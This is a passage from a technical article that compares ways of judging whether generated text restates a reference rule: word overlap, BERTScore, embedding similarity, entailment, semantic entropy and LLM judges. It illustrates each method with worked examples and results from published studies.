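In "written consent", the closest match for "agreed" is "consent" (cosine 0.8) and the closest match for "writing" is "written" (0.96), so recall and precision are both 0.88. In "not agreed in writing", both reference words have an exact match, so recall is 1. "Not" is closest to "agreed" (0.6), so precision is (0.6 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.87. The output "agreed" has a precision of 1, but its cosine with "writing" is 0, so recall is 0.5.

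| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cosine of averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "written consent" (like A) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| "not agreed in writing" (like B) | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| "agreed" (like C) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The negated output gets the highest F1 because "not" contributes only one term to the precision. In the full text of B, it would be one of at least 18 tokens. A real model would also give "agreed" a somewhat different vector after "not", but this would lower the score only to the extent that the vector changed.

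The example also shows why precision and recall are worth recording separately. The low recall of "agreed" points to an omission, but F1 stays the same if the output and the reference trade places, so F1 alone can't distinguish an omission from an addition. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, on image captions, recall correlated with human judgements of the captioning systems at 0.888, F1 at 0.322 and precision at −0.105. For translation, they found F1 the most reliable of the three.

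BERTScore can also give rare tokens more weight. A token's weight is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so a token found in 1 of 100 references has a weight of 4.6, one found in a third has 1.1, and one found in all has 0. Zhang and colleagues found that this helped slightly in some tests and not in others. It could do harm for a rule book, because words like "not" and "only" occur in many rules and would count for even less.

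On machine translation, BERTScore agreed with human scores clearly better than BLEU did. For single sentences translated from German to English, the rank correlation was 0.550 for BERTScore and 0.415 for BLEU. The gap was much smaller for comparisons of entire translation systems, which average over a whole test set. There the correlation was 0.999 for BERTScore and 0.971 for BLEU. Averaging cancels out many errors on individual sentences, but that doesn't help a company that must accept or reject one restatement of R.

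Zhang and colleagues also tested the measures on PAWS, a dataset made by swapping words to get pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings, as in "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings, so guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary question pairs from the website Quora, BLEU reached 0.707 and BERTScore 0.761. On PAWS, BLEU fell to 0.527 and BERTScore to 0.685. BERTScore fell less, but it still scored the pair with different meanings higher almost a third of the time.

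### One vector for a whole text

A sentence embedding represents a whole text as one vector. The simplest method is to average the token vectors, as in the last column of the table above. The average is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the reference "agreed in writing" and (0.53, 0.33, 0.27) for "not agreed in writing", and the cosine between them is 0.90. Some models instead use the vector of the first or last token. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

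Developers of embedding models usually add a training stage that raises the cosine between related texts and lowers it between other texts. This makes the cosine far more useful, but the result depends on which pairs the developers treat as related. If they count two questions on the same subject as related, the training does little to separate R from B.

The documentation for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes an example on its *Embedding Distance* page. The distance, by default 1 minus the cosine similarity, is 0.038 between "I shall go" and "I will go" and 0.097 between "I shall go" and "I shan't go". The paraphrase is correctly rated closer, but a cut-off of 0.1 would also accept "I shan't go", which means the opposite. The page also runs the comparison with a placeholder model intended for software tests, and both distances are practically zero.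 A team that left such a placeholder in its checking program by mistake would accept every output.

### Speed, repeatability and first filtering

The main argument for these measures is that they need little computation. A model needs to embed each text only once, and the company can then store the vectors and compare a new output with thousands of rules by multiplication and addition. BERTScore needs more computation because it compares every pair of tokens, but it is still quick. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues used it to score 2,998 translations in 15.6 seconds on one graphics card, while BLEU took 5.4 seconds.

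The same texts, model version and settings also give the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. So if a system's average score drops from one month to the next while the references and settings stay the same, its outputs must have changed.

Embeddings are well suited to retrieval, where the goal is to find related texts. They can help someone trace a restatement with no recorded source back to its original rule, or find decided cases that resemble a new one. They also work across languages to some extent. In *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures* (Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues, 2025), English texts and their French translations had an average cosine of 0.80 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, but an average BLEU of 0.13.

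Embedding similarity works as a first filter for the same reason. In the same study, the widely used sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 gave an average cosine of 0.03 for unrelated texts and 0.83 for texts with words replaced by synonyms. A very low score is therefore good evidence that an output is about something else, and a program can reject the output or send it to a person without running a more expensive check. An output with a high score should still go on to that check, because B would pass the filter too. The company should also try the filter on its calibration set, since a terse but correct output such as "No signature, no transfer" might score low.

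### Why a cosine of 0.9 has no fixed meaning

The cosine of two unrelated texts depends heavily on the encoder (the model that produces the embeddings), so a cosine of 0.9 does not mean that two texts are "90% the same". Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of texts for 19 encoders. It was 0.016 for all-mpnet-base, 0.308 for BGE-large, 0.696 for E5-large, 0.954 for RoBERTa-base and 0.996 for GPT-2. A cosine of 0.7 therefore indicates close similarity with all-mpnet-base, but with E5-large it is only about the average for random pairs.

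BERTScore has the same problem, since it averages cosines. According to the change log on PyUp, a site that tracks software packages, BERTScore's range with RoBERTa models is so narrow that good and bad outputs get very similar numbers. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues score a million random sentence pairs, take the average b as a baseline, and rescale each score s to (s − b)/(1 − b). Random pairs then average 0, and identical texts still score 1. For a set of example texts in *bert-score 0.3.13*, CERN's copy of the software's documentation, rescaling lowers F1 from 0.959 to 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change the ranking of outputs.

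Raw scores can also mislead researchers. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had four open language models answer 11,515 questions from Reddit and compared the answers with summaries of what users had written. For each model, the average cosine similarity between answers and summaries was above 99%, although the two shared few words (single-word BLEU was below 8%). Krishnappa and colleagues concluded that the models preserved the meaning while rewording it.

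One of their own examples casts doubt on this. The question was about the strangest unsolved mystery, and the summary mentioned the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote. A model answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which the summary did not mention, and still scored 99.52%. Another model answered a question about common words at work with only a list of office vocabulary and scored 97.95%.

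The encoder probably explains much of this. Krishnappa and colleagues averaged the token vectors of RoBERTa-large. Parupudi used the same averaging with the smaller RoBERTa-base and found a cosine of 0.954 for random pairs. The BERTScore results of Krishnappa and colleagues, between 0.833 and 0.848, are close to the baseline of 0.83. If they used the software's default settings, the rescaled scores would be between about 0.01 and 0.10. A separate entailment model classified 3% to 9% of the answers as following from the summary and 86% to 90% as neither following from it nor contradicting it.

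The company can find its own baseline by scoring outputs against references they weren't meant to match. Each output and reference should be about the same subject, because two different rules about customer records will have a higher cosine similarity than two random texts. If R and a rule about how long to keep customer records score 0.85, a score of 0.88 is weak evidence that an output restates R.

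### Arbitrary cosines in linear models

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that for some models the data don't determine the cosines. They studied a simple recommender system that learns one vector p for each user and one vector q for each item, and predicts the user's interest in the item as p · q. Suppose we multiply the second coordinate of every item vector by 10 and divide the second coordinate of every user vector by 10. The changes cancel in p · q, so all predictions stay the same, but the cosines between item vectors change. The numbers below are invented.

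| Scaling of the items' second coordinate | User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predicted interest in items 1 and 2 | Cosine between the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 5 and 2 | 0.71 |
| multiplied by 10 | (2, 0.3) | (1, 10) | (1, 0) | 5 and 2 | 0.10 |
| divided by 10 | (2, 30) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | 5 and 2 | 0.995 |

Whether training settles on one scaling depends on its penalty for large values, which developers add so that the model doesn't fit noise in the data. One common version penalizes the product of the two learned matrices that determine the predictions. Rescaling doesn't change that product, so all three rows are equally good solutions. In a special case of this version, Steck and colleagues derive a solution in which every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. Another common version penalizes the user vectors and the item vectors separately.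 This fixes the scaling and makes the cosines unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity in practice.

A simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups illustrates the result. Three permitted scalings of the same trained model produced very different patterns of similarity between the items.

Steck and colleagues' proof covers only linear models. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where layers may have different penalties, but they did not demonstrate this. One remedy they propose is to train the model on the cosine itself, as developers of sentence encoders commonly do. Their result is therefore a stronger reason to avoid taking vectors from inside a general language model than to avoid using an encoder trained for cosine comparison. Even with such an encoder, a cut-off chosen for one model does not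 carry over to another, because training fixes the cosines only for the model being trained.

### The one-number check

To find out when another formula would do better than cosine, Parupudi compared 19 measures on the 19 encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs with similarity, paraphrase or entailment labels. Parupudi scored each measure by its Spearman correlation with the labels, which is 1 when both rank the pairs in the same order.

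The answer depended on how the embeddings vary from text to text. In some encoders, a few coordinates account for much of the variation, a condition known as anisotropy. GPT-2 is the extreme case, with 41% of the variance in one of its 768 coordinates. Such a coordinate dominates the cosine. For example, the invented vectors (100, 1, 2) and (100, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, although their two smaller coordinates are swapped.

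A rank-based measure replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and correlates the ranks. The two vectors become (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 1), with a correlation of 0.5. The large coordinate now counts only as the highest rank, however large it is.

To check an encoder, the company embeds a sample of its own texts, calculates the variance of each coordinate across the sample, and divides the largest variance by the sum of the variances. If one coordinate has a variance of 50 and the other 999 each have a variance of 1, the result is 50/1,049, or about 0.048. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if the result was above 0.01, as it was for nine of the 19. None of the encoders fell between 0.005 and 0.015, so the data do not show exactly where the cutoff belongs.

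| | Nine crowded encoders | Ten well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average Spearman correlation of cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Gain from the rank-based measure | 0.053 | none |
| Gain from the best alternative on each dataset | 0.055 | 0.001 |

Cosine was practically unbeatable on the well-spread encoders, but the rank-based measure and several measures that add up absolute differences between coordinates did better on the crowded ones. Their gain over cosine tended to be larger when the largest coordinate held a greater share of the variance, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across all 19 encoders.

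Parupudi also tested whether the crowded directions cause the problem. Removing the ten directions with the most variance from the crowded encoders raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the ten directions with the most variance made cosine slightly worse. Parupudi acknowledges that the test is not conclusive, because removing a direction also removes any other information in it.

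For a company, switching to a better encoder helps more than switching formulas. Even with the best alternative measure, the crowded encoders averaged about 0.38, far below the 0.60 that the well-spread ones reached with plain cosine. An encoder's training is a useful but imperfect guide to whether it is well spread. Most encoders trained for cosine comparison were, but E5-Mistral was crowded despite such training, and multilingual BERT was well spread without it. Most of the encoders were English and all the texts were short, so the results may not hold for other languages or long documents.

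The same cosine can mean different things in different encoders, even if they pass the check. E5-large passes easily, with 0.002, but random pairs have a cosine of 0.696. An encoder that passes may also fail to separate texts with similar wording but different meanings. On PAWS, the well-spread encoders had an average correlation of 0.236, compared with 0.857 on a standard set of sentence pairs with similarity ratings.

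### Negations that score above synonyms

Nikiema and colleagues tested this weakness. They started with short descriptions of programming tasks from the website Stack Overflow and used a program to create variants by replacing words with synonyms, inserting or removing a negation, or replacing words with antonyms. They also paired unrelated descriptions. People then rated 163 pairs of each type from 0 to 4 to confirm how the meanings were related. The study covered 18 measures, some of them only for computer code. The table gives average scores on text for seven of the measures.

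| Measure | Synonyms | Negation | Antonyms | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

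BERTScore gave negated texts and texts with antonyms a higher average score than texts with synonyms, 0.95 against 0.92. Rescaling the scores with the unrelated pairs as the baseline would widen the gap, to 0.72 for negations against 0.56 for synonyms, but would not correct the order. Of the embedding models, only text-embedding-3-large scored synonyms higher than negations, and the difference was 0.01.

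The synonym pairs had much lower BLEU scores than the negated pairs, so they probably differed in more words. This makes the comparison a harder test of the measures than one with equal amounts of rewording, but A and B differ from R in the same uneven way.

These averages don't show how often a negated text outscored its counterpart with synonyms. But a cut-off that accepts most texts with synonyms would also accept a large share of the negated ones.

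The two LLM judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 (both from 2024), gave contrary texts far lower scores than texts with synonyms. Their scores for unrelated pairs are less certain, because a later table in the same study gives different values for what Nikiema and colleagues describe as the same prompt. GPT-4o's score is 0.00 there instead of 0.27, and DeepSeek-V3's is 0.11 instead of 0.46.

### Euclidean distance

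Nikiema and colleagues attribute part of the failure to cosine similarity. They report that Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, improved results by 24% to 66% with the same embeddings. If that were right, switching the distance measure, a one-line code change, would fix much of the problem.

For vectors of length 1, it cannot change the ranking. The squared distance is

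|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

For vectors of length 1, which many encoders already produce, a higher cosine always means a smaller distance, so both measures rank all pairs in the same order. In the miniature example, after scaling the averaged vectors to length 1, "not agreed in writing" is at a distance of 0.45 from the reference, "written consent" at 0.61 and "agreed" at 0.77, so the negated output is still the closest.

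The ranking can change if the vectors have different lengths, so the claim needs checking against the data. It comes from tests by Nikiema and colleagues on computer code, using CodeBERT, a model trained on programs and their comments. In equivalent pairs, the second program was a version of the first that behaved the same, for example with renamed variables. In altered pairs, a small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign, made the second program behave differently. Nikiema and colleagues ran both programs in each pair to confirm this. Their table lists Euclidean results as similarity scores, so higher means more alike.

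| Pairs | Cosine | Euclidean score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent code, same language | 0.998 | 0.688 | 31% |
| Equivalent code, different languages | 0.992 | 0.595 | 40% |
| Altered code | 0.999 | 0.758 | 24% |
| Code for unrelated problems | 0.966 | 0.331 | 66% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the claimed improvement of 24% to 66% is the fall in score for altered and unrelated code. Both scores for equivalent code fell too, and by more than the score for altered code. Altered code still scores above equivalent code (0.758 against 0.688) when it should score below it, and the gap has grown from 0.001 to 0.070. GraphCodeBERT, a related model, has the same problem, with 0.615 for altered code and 0.531 for equivalent code. The Euclidean scores separate unrelated code further from the rest, but the four averages are in the same order as with cosine.

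The study also reports a false positive rate of 99.9% for CodeBERT. This appears to be the average cosine for altered code, 0.999, expressed as a percentage. An average score is not a false positive rate, which depends on the cut-off.

Nikiema and colleagues themselves found almost no benefit on ordinary text. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the score for negated texts was 0.88 under both measures, and the score for antonyms rose from 0.77 to 0.79. Euclidean distance also brought no benefit in Parupudi's larger comparison, where its average correlation was lower than cosine's by 0.006 for the crowded encoders and by 0.0002 for the others.

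Euclidean distance has one mathematical advantage: it satisfies the triangle inequality, which 1 minus the cosine does not. For example, suppose three vectors of length 1 point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. With 1 minus the cosine, each 45-degree step has a distance of 0.29, so the two steps add up to less than the distance of 1 between the first and last vectors. Euclidean distance is the better choice for search programs that rely on the triangle inequality to skip comparisons. It finds the same nearest neighbours as cosine if the vectors have length 1.

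Training the model on difficult pairs affects the results more than the choice of distance does. Zhang and colleagues report that a version of BERT trained to recognise duplicate Quora questions reached an AUC of 0.963 on ordinary pairs but only 0.351 on PAWS, which means that it usually ranked the word-swapped pairs above the true paraphrases. After further training that included PAWS examples, it reached 0.831 on PAWS. The company could train a model on minimal edits of its own rules in the same way, provided it keeps separate pairs for testing.

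## Comparing texts by entailment and LLM judges

Word overlap and embeddings measure how closely two texts resemble each other, and B closely resembles R. A more direct approach is to check what follows from each text, using either a small model trained to label pairs of sentences or an LLM judge.

### Entailment in both directions

Two texts mean the same if each entails the other. To test an output, a program checks whether the output follows from the reference and whether the reference follows from the output. In each direction it picks one of three labels: entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither). The table applies the test to the three restatements and to a new one, D: "A customer's records may go to an outside firm only if the customer has agreed in writing and a manager has approved."

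| Output | Does the output follow from R? | Does R follow from the output? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | same meaning |
| B | no, contradiction | no, contradiction | contrary meaning |
| C | yes | no | weaker than R |
| D | no | yes | stronger than R |

R entails C, but C doesn't entail R, because C also accepts spoken agreement. So if the reference entails the output but not the reverse, the output has lost something, such as a condition. If the output entails the reference but not the reverse, the output has added something, such as the manager's approval in D.

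Exceptions need more care because they add words while weakening the rule. Suppose an output repeats R and adds "except for our suppliers". If the exception merely leaves suppliers outside the rule, the output follows from R but R doesn't follow from the output, as with C. If the exception gives suppliers permission, the output contradicts R. The direction in which entailment fails shows whether the output is weaker or stronger than the reference, whatever its length, but not whether the difference is material. An output that repeats R and adds "Consent forms are at reception" gets the same result as D, so someone still has to compare the addition with the list of material differences.

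Short answers often entail nothing by themselves. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out that "Paris" is not a statement, but it entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?" So they gave the entailment model the question along with both answers. The company should do the same with an output like "Only with a signature", which means little without the question about customer records.

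Farquhar and colleagues tried a model trained specifically to label entailment and several general language models, including GPT-3.5. They chose GPT-3.5 because its labels agreed well with those of human raters.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues used two-way entailment to look for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily when a model answers the same question again. Their program first collects several answers to one question, ten in the main experiments. It then takes the answers in turn and compares each with one member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group, and if it matches no group, it starts a new one. Finally, the program calculates

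semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p × ln p),

where p is the share of answers in a group. The full version weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it. Simply counting the answers performed about as well, and it also works for models that don't reveal their probabilities.

Here are five invented answers to the question "When may we send a customer's records to an outside firm?"

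| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| Only with the customer's written consent. | 1 |
| Only if the customer has agreed in writing. | 1 |
| Never without the customer's agreement in writing. | 1 |
| Only if the customer has agreed, in writing or by phone. | 2 |
| Whenever the firm asks for them. | 3 |

The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. If the program treated every wording as a separate answer, it would get five groups and an entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61, the maximum for five answers. If all five answers had the same meaning, the entropy would be 0.

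Semantic entropy would also be 0 if the model answered "Whenever the firm asks for them" five times, because it measures how widely a model's answers spread, without using a reference. To measure distance from R, the company could group R with the answers and count the share of answers that fall in R's group, which is 3/5 in the example.

Spread is still a useful warning sign. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 for telling wrong answers from right ones. Entropy calculated from the exact wording reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true, after showing it alternative answers, reached 0.698. These tests used models that are now several generations old, such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that asking the model about its own answer worked better with larger models, so the advantage of semantic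 entropy may be smaller today.

Two-way entailment can also be too strict. In one test, a model sometimes answered that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998 and sometimes that it did so on 1 October 1998. The exact date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the answers in different groups and flagged a confabulation, although the day probably didn't matter to the person asking.

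Later work has dealt mainly with answers that are consistent and wrong. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can answer questions about a picture it cannot see by querying an image model. An LLM groups the image model's repeated replies by meaning, and the language model receives the number that match. In one case, four of five replies wrongly placed a woman behind a man. The entropy of a four-to-one split is 0.50, well below the 0.95 in the example above. The image model had also described the couple as walking arm in arm, so asking a different question could expose the mistake, while repeating the same one would not.

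That approach raised accuracy on perception questions from 20.3%, for one image model by itself, to 50.8%, for the best language model questioning it. Nguyen and colleagues had kept only questions that the image models usually got wrong, so their results don't show how often agreement misleads in ordinary use.

*An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* similarly points out that explanations can have low entropy and still be invalid. By contrast, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as ready to use as a safety gate in hospitals. Such a gate could stop answers that vary in meaning, but it would let through a wrong dose that the model gives every time.

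### Comparing claim by claim

A two-way test gives one result for the whole text, which is too coarse for a page of rules. Nearly every long output leaves something out or adds something, so it would fail in both directions. A program can instead split both texts into claims and calculate two shares:

precision = (number of output claims that the reference supports) / (number of output claims),

recall = (number of reference claims that the output covers) / (number of reference claims).

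Here a text supports or covers a claim if the text entails the claim. C's only claim, the one about agreement, is one of R's two claims, so C's precision is 1/1 and its recall is 1/2.

Now suppose the company has a page of ten claims about customer records, one of which is R, and an AI system writes two summaries of the page. The numbers are invented.

| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the summary | 10 | 8 |
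| Supported by the reference | 9 | 8 |
| Contradicted by the reference | 1 | 0 |
| Reference claims covered | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Summary 1 reproduces nine claims correctly and replaces R with B. Summary 2 leaves out the opening hours of the reception desk and the colour of the consent form. Summary 1 has the higher F1, although staff who follow it will send out records without consent. The problem is worse in longer texts, since one contradiction among 100 claims would still give a precision of 0.99.

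The program should therefore count contradicted claims separately from claims that the reference doesn't mention. It can then reject any output that contradicts or omits a material claim, and use the averages only to rank the rest.

The result also depends on how the program splits and checks the claims. If it splits R into "records may go to an outside firm" and "the customer has agreed in writing", it loses the "only if" that connects them, and B would support the first fragment. Each reference claim should also be compared with the whole output. Suppose an output repeats R and later adds "Our suppliers are exempt." A program that looks for a matching sentence will mark R as covered, but the output as a whole no longer entails R because it lets suppliers have records without consent.

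Extracting claims from a text is useful even without a reference. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and they calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Regenerating each sentence instead would not have worked, because the new version might describe the person's family where the original described their job. The entropy, averaged over each claim's questions, identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

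### Designing an LLM judge

An LLM judge can carry out any of these checks or compare two texts as a whole. Its designer has to decide what kind of answer it gives, how many criteria it applies and how to present the texts to it.

A binary verdict, such as "materially different" or "not materially different", matches the decision the company must make and the labels in its calibration set. A graded score carries more information and lets the company move the cut-off later, but its middle grades can be hard to interpret. The judges in Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), *Judge's Verdict*, gave an answer 0 for no alignment with the reference, 2 for partial alignment and 4 for exact alignment. C would probably get a 2, and so would an output that left out something trivial. If the company uses such a scale for R, it should reject every 2 or have a person read it.

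A judge can apply several criteria at once, but a single verdict then hides which one decided the result. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a typical prompt for choosing the better of two responses. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and asks for one overall choice or a tie. With such a prompt, a detailed and friendly version of B could make up for its inaccuracy. For R, the company could ask two separate questions:

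- Does the output allow any transfer that the reference forbids?
- Does the output forbid any transfer that the reference allows?

Both answers should be no for A. The answer to the question about forbidden transfers should be yes for B and C, and the answer to the question about allowed transfers should be yes for D. The two questions express the two directions of entailment in everyday language, and a reviewer can check their answers more easily than a score.

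The order of the texts can affect a judge's answer. The *TrustJudge* prompt tells the judge to ignore it, but an instruction does not guarantee the result. Han and colleagues ran each judge twice with the answer and the reference in different orders and averaged the results:

score = ½ × (first grade / 4 + second grade / 4).

Grades of 4 and 2 give 0.75. Grades of 4 and 0 give 0.5, the same as two grades of 2, but a pair of grades that switches between "exact alignment" and "no alignment" is unusable. It is better to save both grades and send large disagreements to a person.

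Some pairs of texts should not be scored, because they deal with different matters. *Robusto-2* (Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues, 2026) compared how 20 people and ten AI models answered questions about dashcam videos from Lima and New York. Its judge first decided whether two answers could be meaningfully compared. If so, it scored them 2 for strong agreement, 1 for partial agreement, −1 for partial disagreement or −2 for strong disagreement. The judge found 36,943 of 43,500 pairs of answers comparable for factual questions, and 34,411 of 43,500 for hypothetical questions, such as what would have caused a crash.

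Without the first stage, a judge might treat an answer about something else as a disagreement. In the company's case, an output about how long to keep records neither contradicts nor restates R. It should get its own label, because the remedy is to find the right reference or regenerate the output.

Cespedes and colleagues also asked for ratings from 1 to 10. They compared these by subtraction instead of using the LLM judge, because the judge often scored the same pair of numbers differently from one run to the next. Ordinary code is also the better way to compare dates, amounts and deadlines in a rule.

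Using several judges can reduce errors, depending on how their votes are combined. Suppose three judges each wrongly accept 10% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for accepting an output | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 10% | 10% |
| At least two of three accept | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three accept | 0.1% | 27.1% |

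Requiring all three judges to accept suits a company that most wants to avoid false acceptances. But real judges share weaknesses, and if all three overlook a missing "in writing", C passes under every rule in the table. This is a realistic worry, because most judges in the medical-note experiments by Fox and colleagues did little better than guessing on omissions.

It also helps to choose a judge from a different model family than the system it checks. In *Robusto-2*, the judge and some of the compared AI models belonged to the Qwen family. On the scale from −2 to 2, the average agreement between people and AI models was 0.218 with the Qwen-family models and −0.004 without them. Cespedes and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the shared family. The Qwen models could also have answered more like people did, and the study has no human scores that would settle the question.

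A small model may be enough. Saparina and Lapata found an average difference of 1.4% in judgement accuracy between a judge with 4 billion parameters and one with 235 billion. When the two disagreed, the smaller judge was usually stricter, rejecting rewordings that were less obvious. For a rule like R, a judge that is too strict is safer than one that is too lenient, though it could reject A.

### How often judges agree with people

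Han and colleagues tested 54 language models as judges on 1,994 answers. Three people had also scored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference, and their average kappa with each other was 0.801. The best judge, Mixtral 8x22B, had an average kappa of 0.813 with the people, and Llama 3 70B had 0.811. Some newer and better-known models agreed with the people less, including Claude Sonnet 4 (0.768), GPT-4o (0.728) and GPT-5-chat (0.720). The smallest Llama model, with a billion parameters, had a kappa of 0.005.

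Many earlier studies reported correlation instead, which can hide that a judge is consistently too lenient. Suppose people score four outputs 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and a judge scores them 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The correlation is perfect, but the judge matches none of the human scores. Of the 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of those also passed a second test, which required the judge's kappa to be no more than one standard deviation below the average kappa between people. That standard deviation comes from three pairs of people, so the line between passing and failing is not very reliable.

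*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) used more recent judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) for a different task, labelling the roles in users' prompts and deciding whether a model's response was "oracular". As measured by kappa, the judges agreed with two experts somewhat less on average than the experts agreed with each other.

| Study and task | Kappa between people | Kappa between judges and people |
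|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, scoring answers against a reference | 0.801 | 0.005 to 0.813 |
| *LLMs as Oracles*, roles in prompts | 0.68 | 0.56 to 0.71 |
| *LLMs as Oracles*, oracular responses | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.66 |

Judges are much more accurate when they are given a reference answer. In what Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the judge sees the question, the correct answer and the output, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. They compared this with asking a judge whether an output is correct without showing it the answer. On difficult maths problems, they used Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, to measure how well the judges agreed with a program that checked the answers. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 with the correct answer and 0.72 without it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the correct answer, higher than the far larger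 DeepSeek-V3 without it.

Maths answers are short and easy to compare, so Chandak and colleagues also had people grade 800 answers to exam questions in ordinary language. They reported results for 493 questions from one collection and 126 from another. When given a reference answer, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters agreed with the human graders almost as well as they agreed with each other, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models were within the range of human agreement. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded without a reference, over 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

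These results support using a judge to compare restatements with R, but the questions all had a single correct answer. Chandak and colleagues also did not test outputs written to make the judge wrongly accept them, such as vague answers or several answers at once. An output like "Get the customer's consent, in writing where appropriate" could be difficult for a judge, because it contains all the right words but leaves the reader to decide when consent should be in writing.

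A high kappa can also hide the one error that matters most to the company. Suppose people accept 500 of 1,000 outputs and reject the other 500, including 50 that drop "in writing" as C does. A judge agrees with them on everything except those 50, which it accepts. The observed agreement is 0.95 and the chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.5, so

κ = (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9.

The judge's kappa is higher than every kappa in the table, yet the judge misses every dropped condition. The company should therefore calculate the false acceptance rate separately for each type of error in its calibration set. It will also need those rates later to correct the figures it reports.

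### When judges and embeddings disagree

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained language models to name the topic of their own additional training. An LLM judge scored each guess against the true topic from 1 to 5. To check that the results didn't depend on the judge, Goel and colleagues scored the guesses again with an embedding model. They rescaled its cosines to the same range with the formula

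score = 1 + 4 × (cosine − lowest cosine) / (highest cosine − lowest cosine).

The average scores led to the same overall conclusion, that the new method did better than the simpler ones it was meant to beat. But individual scores sometimes differed widely. These are the most extreme cases.

| Guess | True topic | Judge | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Oracle of Delphi | 5 | 2.73 |
| science | Unfalsifiable Claim | 4 | 1.72 |
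| Internet memes | Expanding Brain | 4 | 1.69 |
| statistics | Confusion of Correlation and Causation | 4 | 1.63 |
| Halo | Halo Effect in Marketing | 1 | 3.54 |
| Expanding Brain Cells | Expanding Brain | 2 | 4.48 |
| Mass gatherings | Mass | 1 | 3.03 |
| Machine Learning | Learning Agility | 1 | 2.58 |

The Pythia was the priestess who spoke as the Oracle of Delphi, so the judge correctly treated the names as equivalent even though they share no words. In the lower half of the table, the guesses share a word with the true topic but mean something else. Goel and colleagues conclude that the embedding model gives higher scores to texts that share words, and that the judge is better at detecting shared concepts. This fits the negation tests by Nikiema and colleagues, in which most embedding models, but not the LLM judges, scored negated texts above synonyms.

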